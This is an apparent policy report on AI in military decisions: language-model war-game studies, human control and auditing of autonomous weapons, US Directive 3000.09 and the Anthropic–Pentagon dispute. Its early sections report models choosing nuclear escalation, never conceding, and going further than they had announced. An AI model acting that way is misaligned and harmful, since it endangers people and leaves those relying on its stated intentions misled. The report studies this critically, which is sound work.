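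Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level. A model's game against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Limited nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
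| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The rates of nuclear use may be somewhat too high. They include every action at or above the rung for a limited nuclear strike, but two of the higher rungs are only threats. A model that threatened the enemy's cities without launching a strike would apparently count as having used nuclear weapons.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which an accident raised to the highest. In one of these cases, on turn 19 of a 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes that it described in its written reasoning as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into an attack on cities. A few of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text explicitly says that it did not.

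No model chose a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to send all forces back to their starting positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices. The opposing model de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those at or above limited nuclear use.

The scoring makes this less surprising. The side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, so a side that made a concession while its rival attacked would lose more territory than one that did nothing. Nuclear strikes gained extra territory against conventional forces. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. The models received the changes in territory after each turn. Under these rules, a human player who wanted to win might seldom make concessions either.

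### What did the deadlines do?

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, the median of its most escalatory action in each game was the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, and it lost to every other model it played. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, that median rose to a level between a threat against cities and a final warning before a strategic strike, and GPT-5.2 won six of eight games. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline.

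GPT-5.2's opponents had come to expect restraint from it. In the game that ended on turn 19, Gemini observed in its reasoning that GPT-5.2 repeatedly failed to do what it announced, and it predicted a conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. Claude made a similar mistake in a 12-turn game that it was winning comfortably. It took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

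Chance is unlikely to explain the change, even with so few games. Excluding its game against itself, GPT-5.2 reached the level of limited nuclear use in one of four open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, the three games in which it stayed below that level would all be open-ended only about one time in 55.

However, the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming briefings, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the two. In one of these scenarios, each player read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Two of the three all-out wars occurred in that scenario. Under Ellsberg's rule for striking first, a calculating person who believed such a briefing would strike too. In another briefing, players read that losing meant the end of their country's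 independence and that all options must be considered.

The small sample matters more for rare choices. Claude never chose all-out nuclear war in 14 appearances, and Payne calls this a firm ceiling. But a model that chose it in one appearance in ten would still avoid it in all 14 about 23 per cent of the time.

The models' use of announcements matters for deterrence. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. When the stakes were higher, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases, and its rivals did not adapt, although they had the record of its earlier moves. A government that let such a model write its public warnings could find that they no longer described what its forces would do.

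### Can users make a model more cautious?

Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce escalation in Rivera's game with changes that a user without technical training could make. They kept the peaceful starting scenario and used a single small model, Mistral-7B, whose makers had done less to train it to avoid harmful answers. They expected it to escalate quickly, which would make it a hard test of their changes.

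The researchers first changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and at a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely one. Raising the temperature makes it pick unusual words more often. They also tested three additions, each under 50 words, to instructions of about 1,800 words. One summarised research on escalation. The other two told the model to write private notes before acting, in one case about balancing its goals against the risk of provoking others and in the other about de-escalation. They ran each version ten times.

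| Change | Average escalation score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Notes on balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear actions were already rare, at 0.08 per country in each game, or about one in 400 actions, and there were none with the notes on de-escalation. Violent actions fell by more than 80 per cent with either those notes or the lowest temperature setting. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

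They show that some alarming results came from careless use, but it is less clear that their remedies would keep working through a long crisis. Escalation still rose over the 14 days. With the notes on de-escalation, the final day's score was 6.5, compared with 11.1 in the unmodified game. That 6.5 was slightly above the unmodified game's average across all days.

How well the remedies work also depends on who is using the model. If one sentence can make it much less aggressive, a commander who wants aggressive options can presumably write one that makes it more so. A low temperature suppresses unlikely choices, which helps when violent choices are unlikely. If a briefing made an attack the most likely choice, a low temperature would make the model attack more consistently.

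The game also doesn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, as Elbaum and Panter admit, so a country that gave in to every demand would score very well. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 showed the most restraint and lost every match against another model.

### Where does the escalation come from?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that war games themselves produce much of the escalation seen in AI players. The two analysts work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They put AI players in charge of Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute, and let the players set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. When the analysts gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war and held no demonstrations.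 When the analysts then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons heavily.

They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell what made the difference. Their players, unlike Payne's, had neither a menu of actions nor assigned goals. In an earlier essay, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blamed the models' training text, which contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about backing down.

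The structure of the game can't fully explain how the models behaved, because different models behaved very differently under the same rules. In one of Payne's scenarios, a test of alliance leadership, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini, given the same briefings, escalated to threats against cities in a game that lasted 16 turns. But GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in the scenarios with deadlines, so a model's disposition can't fully explain its behavior either.

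A model may also be repeating history. When League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A crisis modelled on the Cold War might similarly lead a model to repeat old strategic writing. Payne replies that models imitating the Cold War should have been careful, since real leaders managed those crises without using nuclear weapons. This answers the charge that the models copied the leaders, but they could also have drawn on the strategists, and Payne himself notes that much of the strategists' writing treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

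Human players are an imperfect standard. League and Dawson point out that games push people towards action more than real life does, and that players' backgrounds and moods affect the results. No war has been fought in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so neither kind of player can be checked against a real record at the highest levels of escalation.

### From a simulated president to a naval gun

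An automatic gun such as Phalanx reacts only to how an object moves, so an experiment in which a language model plays a president can't be used to estimate how often the gun would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. The Patriot systems that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 didn't use a language model either, so changing a model's temperature setting would not have prevented those shootdowns.

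The language-model games are more relevant to the use of models as advisers. Elbaum and Panter give the example of a staff officer who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. A model that seldom suggests concessions could make a commander more likely to use force, even though a person makes the decision. None of these studies measured that effect on a real staff. Newer versions have also replaced all three models Payne tested, as he expected, and his percentages may not apply to the newer ones.

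The results agree most clearly that small changes to a model's task can greatly change how violently it plays. Adding a goal for one side had this effect in League and Dawson's few runs, and adding a sentence about de-escalation had it in Elbaum and Panter's. The evidence that language models are inherently warlike or inherently cautious is much weaker.

### A better experiment

League and Dawson would begin with one fixed version of one model and one scenario, and vary only whether the players have assigned goals and whether they choose from a menu. They estimate this would take a few hundred runs. Payne's results are a reason to add two variations. One would give the same briefing with and without a deadline, to separate the effect of time pressure from that of frightening language. The other would change the scoring so that a concession could sometimes leave both sides better off. If the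 models still never made a concession, the cause would more probably be the models than the scoring.

Repeated runs would not correct a model's bias. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale that reads heavy every time someone uses it. They therefore want to test several models and compare them with people and with mathematically optimal play.

To learn about autonomous weapons from war games, researchers would need players to command forces that can fire by themselves. They could randomly give some teams weapons that fire automatically and others weapons that need approval, and present both groups with the same false alarms. They would then compare how many wrongful shots each group fired, how often the other side retaliated, and whether anyone managed to stop the exchange. Random assignment is practical with experienced players. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis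 games from early 2023 that used it. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security and received different information about how far a rival had adopted AI.

The main obstacle is recruiting enough players. Suppose that 20 per cent of games escalate when the weapons need approval and 40 per cent when they fire automatically. Researchers would need about 160 games to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. With ten players in each game and nobody playing twice, they would have to recruit about 1,600 people with military or diplomatic experience.

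## How can people keep such a system under control?

People exert most of their control over an autonomous weapon before they switch it on. Afterwards, a radio link may fail or a supervisor may look away, but the limits in the weapon's instructions still apply.

### Limits set before activation

The commander of a drone that searches for missile launchers can limit what types of object it attacks, where and for how long it searches, and how many attacks it makes.

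A limit on target type keeps the drone from attacking bridges or tanks, but it fails when the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher. Limits on area and duration reduce the number of chances to make that mistake. Suppose one lorry resembling a launcher turns up in every ten square kilometres each hour. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours will come across about 20. If it searches ten square kilometres for 15 minutes, it will come across about one every four missions. If the software mistakes one in 20 of these lorries for a launcher, the long search leads on average to one wrongful attack per mission and the short search to one every 80 missions.

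However, the short search will also find fewer launchers, unless the commander already knows roughly where they are. An area limit can fail if the enemy broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, so that the drone leaves the area while its computer still calculates that it is inside. A column of refugees may also enter the area after launch.

A cap on the number of attacks is the best protection against a fault that a whole fleet shares. If 1,000 drones have the same fault and each may attack once, they could make 1,000 wrongful attacks. If the commander releases 20 at a time and checks the results before sending more, the fault can cause at most 20. The cap fails when the enemy sets out 20 cheap decoys, or when the commander can't find out what the first 20 hit.

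### Approval, veto and the time for each

A person who must approve each attack, or a supervisor who can veto it, can prevent an attack that is within the set limits but shouldn't happen in the circumstances, such as one on a launcher parked beside a school bus. The two arrangements differ when the person does nothing, perhaps because he is distracted or his screen has failed. A weapon that needs approval then holds fire, and a real threat may get through, while a weapon that is only subject to a veto attacks and may hit something harmless.

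Whether either is practical depends on how much time people have to decide. Suppose a ship's crew first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying towards them at 850 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound. It will reach the ship in about 29 seconds. The crew wants to destroy it five kilometres away with an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second. The missile gets there after about 23.5 seconds and the interceptor needs five, so the crew must launch within about 18.5 seconds. If the radar and computer take four seconds to confirm the track, the crew has about 14 seconds to decide.

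That may be enough for an alert officer who already knows that no friendly aircraft are nearby, but probably not for one who hears the first alarm in a month at four in the morning.

Now suppose that 20 apparent drones will arrive together in 50 seconds, and one is actually a friendly helicopter. Even if the ship could fire at all of them instantly, one officer would have only 2.5 seconds to check each. A veto is of limited help because he still has to check all 20 to find the helicopter. If he approved the whole group at once, he would probably miss it. If each check takes ten seconds, the ship needs four officers.

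Software could also handle the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones to the officer. If three tracks were doubtful, he would have nearly 17 seconds for each. This works only if the software reliably identifies doubtful cases, and a model in unfamiliar conditions can produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

| Task | Time for a person to decide | Practical control |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a missile two kilometres from a ship | A few seconds at most | Limits set beforehand |
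| Stopping one missile first seen at 25 kilometres | About 14 seconds | Veto, or approval by an alert crew |
| Stopping 20 drones that arrive together | 2.5 seconds each | Limits set beforehand, with a veto over the group |
| Searching for launchers with a working link | Usually minutes | Approval of each attack |
| Searching for launchers without a link | None after launch | Limits set beforehand |
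| Striking forces that may be preparing to attack | Often hours or days | Approval of each attack, after a search for other explanations |

The need for speed is therefore a good reason to automate interception, but usually not pre-emptive strikes. A mistaken pre-emptive strike also does more damage than a mistaken interception. The hardest case is a launcher that could fire within minutes, because waiting for approval may mean losing the chance to stop it.

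### When the link fails

Engineers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. It can return home, crash somewhere harmless, continue to a target a person has already chosen, or search for a target itself. According to Just Security, Ukrainian operators chose the final targets on their screens in the June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, and the drones could continue after losing the signal.

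A drone that turns back when it loses contact won't attack anything its operator can no longer see. But the enemy can then defeat it with a jammer, so armies under heavy jamming want drones that carry on. Continuing to a chosen target is a reasonable compromise if the flight is short, since the operator has already judged that target. But if the drone can search for a new target, jamming leaves an active weapon with no one supervising it. The 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons prohibited this for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles, which could attack only targets an operator had selected before contact was lost.

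It isn't always safest for a weapon to hold fire when it loses contact with its operators. If a ship's gun stopped working whenever an internal cable failed, one hit could leave the crew defenceless against the next missile. A gun that fires only at fast objects coming towards the ship can keep operating without contact more safely than a drone searching a town can.

### Withdrawing authority

A commander may need to withdraw a weapon's permission to attack because of a ceasefire, a suspicious near miss or a newly discovered fault. Withdrawing permission prevents a known problem from recurring, but it fails if the order can't reach the weapon, or if an enemy can imitate the order and switch off a working defence. The usual protections are to send the order as a coded signal and to give the permission an expiry time, so that a weapon that receives no orders eventually stops attacking.

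People can also accidentally restore a system's authority to fire. When a Patriot battery shot down the American F/A-18 in 2003, the order to bring the launchers to "ready" had let the computer fire at once. A safer design would require a separate, deliberate act to turn automatic fire back on.

Commanders may be reluctant to withdraw authority. If a battery has just shot down a friendly aircraft and enemy missiles are still arriving, switching off the automatic mode could lead to more deaths than the fault does. It helps to decide beforehand what would justify a pause and which slower defence would take over.

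### Do people check the machine's advice?

Approval and veto protect people only if the person in charge can tell when the machine is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with an online aircraft-recognition task. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by shape, practised five times with feedback, and then identified ten more. They had ten or seven seconds for each aircraft, which was partly hidden.

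After most answers, participants received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answers. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, their likelihood of changing it depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. People with the least background had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers conclude that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, and that learning more makes them aware of its limits.

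Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because the advice was often right. Participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, hardly better than chance, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 14 per cent of the time and the civilians 23 per cent, according to the paper's tables, but its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often.

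Kahn and colleagues report that cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. It made almost no difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. They conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggest that military education may help, though they say they can't prove the cause.

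A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the cadets had better reason to keep their first answers, since they got 77 per cent of their practice aircraft right and the civilians got 52 per cent. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. Neither experiment reproduced hours of boredom or the fear of losing a ship.

The cadets' attention to testing is encouraging, but it could not help them in this experiment, because the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the label. On a real ship, the label helps only if the tests were good and still apply. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten did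 not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, though ten projects are too few to establish how common this is.

### Why a person in the loop may add little

People can get worse at checking a machine as it becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 500 correct recommendations will find it hard to examine the next one as if it might be wrong.

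The officer also needs evidence that the machine did not use. Suppose software proposes 100 targets and ten are wrong. An officer who sees only the software's summary might reject three of the ten wrong targets and, by mistake, five of the 90 correct ones. Seven wrongful attacks would still go ahead, and five correct targets would be missed. If a separate camera feed helped him reject eight of the wrong targets, only two wrongful attacks would go ahead.

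Armies often buy such software to save staff, which leaves fewer people to check its work. Kahn and colleagues report that the Maven Smart System, an American targeting program, let 20 people in an army corps work about as well as a cell with more than 2,000 support staff did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people handle as many targets as the larger cell did, each is responsible for about 100 times as many targets as each person was then.

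Rejecting a machine's good advice is also dangerous. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and give the example of the Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner after misreading correct data. So ordering supervisors to distrust the machine is not a solution. They need practice with realistic errors, and with cases where the machine is right but looks wrong.

People also exercise control by setting the machine's confidence threshold. In a footnote on Lavender, the Israeli target database, Kahn and colleagues argue that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Other evidence supports the reports of hasty checks, so this is unsettled. But if commanders accept a threshold at which one name in four is wrong, careful officers below them will have many errors to catch.

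### What counts as meaningful human control?

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013, partly to rule out human approval that is only a formality. Supporters of the idea broadly agree that people should understand what the weapon is likely to do, have enough information and time to decide, and remain accountable. They disagree about whether it can be enough for a person to make the decision before the weapon is activated.

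The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control in 2018. The system's behaviour must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who use it, such as the presence of civilians. At least one person must also understand what the system can do and that they are responsible for its effects.

On these conditions, pressing a button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. An officer who approves 20 targets at 2.5 seconds each has little control over the software's mistakes. A commander who sends a well-tested weapon to search an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes may have considerable control without approving any individual attack. But a government could also claim control over a weapon sent to search a large city for a whole day. A usable standard would need limits on area, time and type of target, which the phrase itself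 doesn't specify.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The directive doesn't require manual control, so people may exercise all this judgment before activating the weapon.

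American officials deliberately made the word "appropriate" flexible, because a ship's gun and a drone over a town need different kinds of supervision. That is sensible, but it also makes the standard hard to break, and an officer can't use it to determine whether 2.5 seconds is enough.

The directive requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. The system must go through testing again if machine learning changes how it operates.

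Senior officials must also approve certain weapons twice. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding. The 2023 text exempts several kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles
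- supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jammers

The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense because they do a narrow job and have been used for decades. But it doesn't prove that they are safe, and they still have to pass the ordinary tests. Patriot is a supervised defence against objects in the air, yet in 2003 it destroyed two aircraft with people inside.

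The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", and a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when that happens. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted transparent reviews and limits on waivers. It also objected that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, according to the Congressional Research Service, though many people believe it does. In the NOTUS news article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive itself, which defines weapons that need no further human action and sets out how to approve them.

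### The order to revise it

The directive is department policy, so a president can have it rewritten without Congress. President Trump did so on 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for removing unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

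Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected a week later. He said the existing directive makes sure that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, can be stopped and resist enemy manipulation. He feared that a hurried revision would weaken these safeguards and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and he doubted that anyone had properly analysed the risks. He asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

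Gallego wanted answers by 26 June. He had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter. He told the site that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war.

Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the automation-bias experiments, worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. He was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he said Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions on force, and a Senate bill would do some of this.

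The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. The Pentagon may have met the deadline without publishing the result, as it revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* also notes that the department has said little about which weapons go through the directive's reviews. The law requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so some members of Congress may know more than the public.

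It is hard to predict how much a new version would change. The 2023 revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but according to Breaking Defense it imposed no major new limits. A new version could also look like a large change and alter little, or it could remove one important sentence.

The Pentagon is preparing people to use these weapons. Vincent reports that the timetable for its Autonomous Warfare Command called for instructions to the services on robotics careers by 4 December 2026. Specialists could become better supervisors than soldiers who first encounter the system in a war, if they have been told what they are expected to supervise.

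### May a supplier set limits?

Companies that make AI can also try to limit how armed forces use it. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks, and Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

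The exceptions left room for a great deal of military work. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran.

The Pentagon has a serious argument against letting suppliers set conditions on how it uses their products. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut the Pentagon's budget, but Anthropic's managers are unelected. Companies that make missiles don't choose the targets. If every supplier attached its own conditions, a commander might have to work out mid-battle which program he could use for what. People have also long disputed the definition of terms such as "fully autonomous", and the company might interpret them more broadly than the officers who rely on the software.

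Anthropic's main argument is that the technology isn't reliable enough. A developer knows its model's failures better than most customers do, and would share the blame if it sold the model for a job it believed the model couldn't do safely. Allowing "any lawful purpose" also gives less protection than it seems to, because American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons, and the main policy on them is a directive that the government can rewrite in 90 days. A specific limit written into the contract would stay in place until both sides agreed to change it.

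Setting a condition before a sale is different from being able to interfere afterwards, and the White House memorandum is mainly about interference. Under the memorandum, no company may be able to prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) presents the memorandum as partly a response to the Anthropic dispute.

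The government has a strong case against interference. A company that could switch off a ship's defences during an attack would endanger the crew, and so would a hacker who gained access to the switch. Commanders should hold the power to withdraw a weapon's authority, because they can see what else would protect their people.

The case against suppliers setting conditions before a sale is weaker, because a government that dislikes the conditions can buy elsewhere, and the memorandum calls for several suppliers. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. That could discourage a supplier from raising an honest doubt about reliability. The Pentagon would do better to test whether the doubt is justified than to punish the supplier for raising it.

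A supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard because the government can buy elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's exclusion. If one company declines to supply a model for autonomous weapons and another accepts, the weapons will still exist, perhaps with a less reliable model. A limit written by Congress would apply to every supplier and would address the Pentagon's objection that a private company has no mandate to decide.

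## How could such a system be audited?

A limit in a law or an order protects people only if somebody can find out whether the weapon stayed within it. Auditors can look for evidence of this before a weapon enters service, while forces are using it, and after an attack.

### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The government's own lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. States don't have to publish the results and rarely do.

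Lawyers can judge whether a rifle is lawful from its design, but for a drone that searches for targets, the answer depends on where it searches. A drone that mistakes one lorry in 20 for a missile launcher might be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful over a motorway. The lawyers need error rates from the engineers, measured in conditions like those the drone will meet. They can then approve it under particular conditions, such as attacking launchers only in open country by day. An auditor can later check whether an attack met those conditions, which is impossible if the lawyers recorded only that the weapon was lawful.

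Article 36 applies to weapons and to any "means or method of warfare", but lawyers disagree about whether this includes software that only advises. A government could therefore use a system like Lavender to choose thousands of targets without giving it a legal review.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a government requires that a weapon attack fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the harmless objects it encounters. Engineers present it with n harmless objects and it attacks none of them. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

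(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

If the weapon completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. At that rate, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing all n trials without failing. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the weapon fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total, and if it fails twice, about 63,000.

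The test is also hard to pass. A weapon that only just met the standard would complete 30,000 trials without failure about one time in 20. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a weapon would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 600,000. A developer with a fairly good weapon will therefore be tempted to stop early or to report only the best batch of trials. An auditor can prevent this by fixing the number of trials beforehand and requiring the developer to report every result.

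Engineers can look for false alarms without firing missiles. They can connect the software to a working radar, disconnect the launcher, and record what the software would have attacked. A radar that tracks 500 airliners a day would provide 30,000 trials in 60 days, more than anyone could afford to run with live missiles.

However, those trials would not be independent, because the same aircraft fly the same routes. Suppose the 30,000 flights amount to 100 situations, each repeated 300 times, and the software always reacts to a given situation in the same way. The engineers then have only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3 per cent, or 300 times the rate they hoped to demonstrate. They will also have seen few of the situations that matter most in war, such as a friendly bomber descending towards the battery with a failed transponder.

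### Simulations and software updates

A simulator can reproduce that bomber as often as the engineers like, and it may run 30,000 encounters overnight. But it includes only the situations its designers thought of. Suppose it represents 90% of the encounters that will occur in a war, and the software makes no mistakes in those. If the software fails in 1 in 100 of the remaining encounters, its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. Running the same simulation more times would never reveal these failures.

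Simulation is better for finding faults than for proving that there are none. Engineers can check a simulator by using it to predict the results of live trials before running them. If the predictions are poor, thousands of simulated runs without a fault are only weak evidence that the system is reliable. People playing the enemy should also devise some of the trials, because they have a reason to think of situations that the designers overlooked.

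Auditors need to reassess the system after each software update, because the earlier trials tested the old version. With ordinary software, engineers can sometimes show that a change to the map display cannot affect how the weapon classifies targets. Retraining a learned model can change parameters throughout it, so correcting how it classifies cranes might cause it to misclassify buses. Engineers can quickly run stored sensor recordings through the new version to catch errors in situations they have already recorded. An auditor should keep some of the recordings secret from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the software until it passed those specific tests.

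If live trials take 60 days and updates arrive every 30, the evidence always comes from an older version. An army can't wait for trial results if the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks. The army could restrict each new version to small areas and a few attacks at a time until the trials catch up.

### A record of each attack

After an attack, investigators need to know what the machine detected, what it did, and what people had told it to do. In 1988, Admiral Fogarty could use the ship's data tapes to correct what the crew of the Vincennes remembered. A useful record for an autonomous weapon would contain at least the following.

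| What to record | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|
| The original sensor data, before any software has summarised it | Whether the object looked like a target |
| The classification, its confidence, the runner-up and the threshold for attacking | Whether the software was nearly undecided |
| The exact version of the software, the model and the target library | Whether other weapons have the same fault |
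| The orders in force, including the permitted area, times and target types | Whether the attack was within its limits |
| What people saw on their screens, what they did, and when | Whether anyone had a real chance to stop the attack |
| Objects that the weapon considered and left alone | How often it came close to a mistake |

All the clocks have to agree, because a few seconds can determine whether an officer approved an attack before or after a warning arrived.

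A ship can easily store the records an audit needs, but a drone that explodes on its target destroys its copy. If the drone's camera produces ten megabits a second during a half-hour flight, the video comes to a little over two gigabytes, which would take 50 hours to send over a weak link of 100 kilobits a second. A single compressed image of the target and a few lines of data would take about 16 seconds, so the drone could send those before it attacks. Its unit could keep a copy of the software and orders it carried. If jamming blocks even that short message, investigators will have the software and orders but no record of what the camera captured.

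The unit that keeps the record may have reason to alter it. Engineers can make changes detectable by including in each entry a code computed from the previous entry, so that changing one entry makes all the later codes wrong. Someone outside the unit needs to hold a copy of the codes, because otherwise the unit could recompute them to hide a change.

Even with a complete record, investigators would not know why a learned model made its choice. They might see that it gave an object a 93 per cent score as a launcher, but that score comes from millions of numbers that no engineer wrote, few of which have a meaning a person could state. Investigators can change parts of the image and run it through the same version of the model again. If the score falls sharply when they paint out a crane's arm, the arm mattered in that image, but they still wouldn't know whether the model relies on the same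 feature in other images.

Tools that highlight the supposedly important parts of an image can mislead. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some popular tools produced much the same picture after the researchers replaced a model's learned numbers with random ones.

Knowing why the model made an error matters more for prevention than for assigning blame. To decide whether a commander or developer was reckless, investigators mainly need to know how often the model confused cranes with launchers and who had been told. But engineers who don't know the cause of an error can't be sure they have fixed it.

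### What is known about the strike on Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). There is no evidence that an autonomous weapon chose the school. The software at issue is Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support system, which combines more than 150 kinds of data for planners and commanders.

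Outsiders established a good deal about the Minab school strike without access to the software. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, from fragments at the site. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images suggest that builders had finished walling it off and giving it its own entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.

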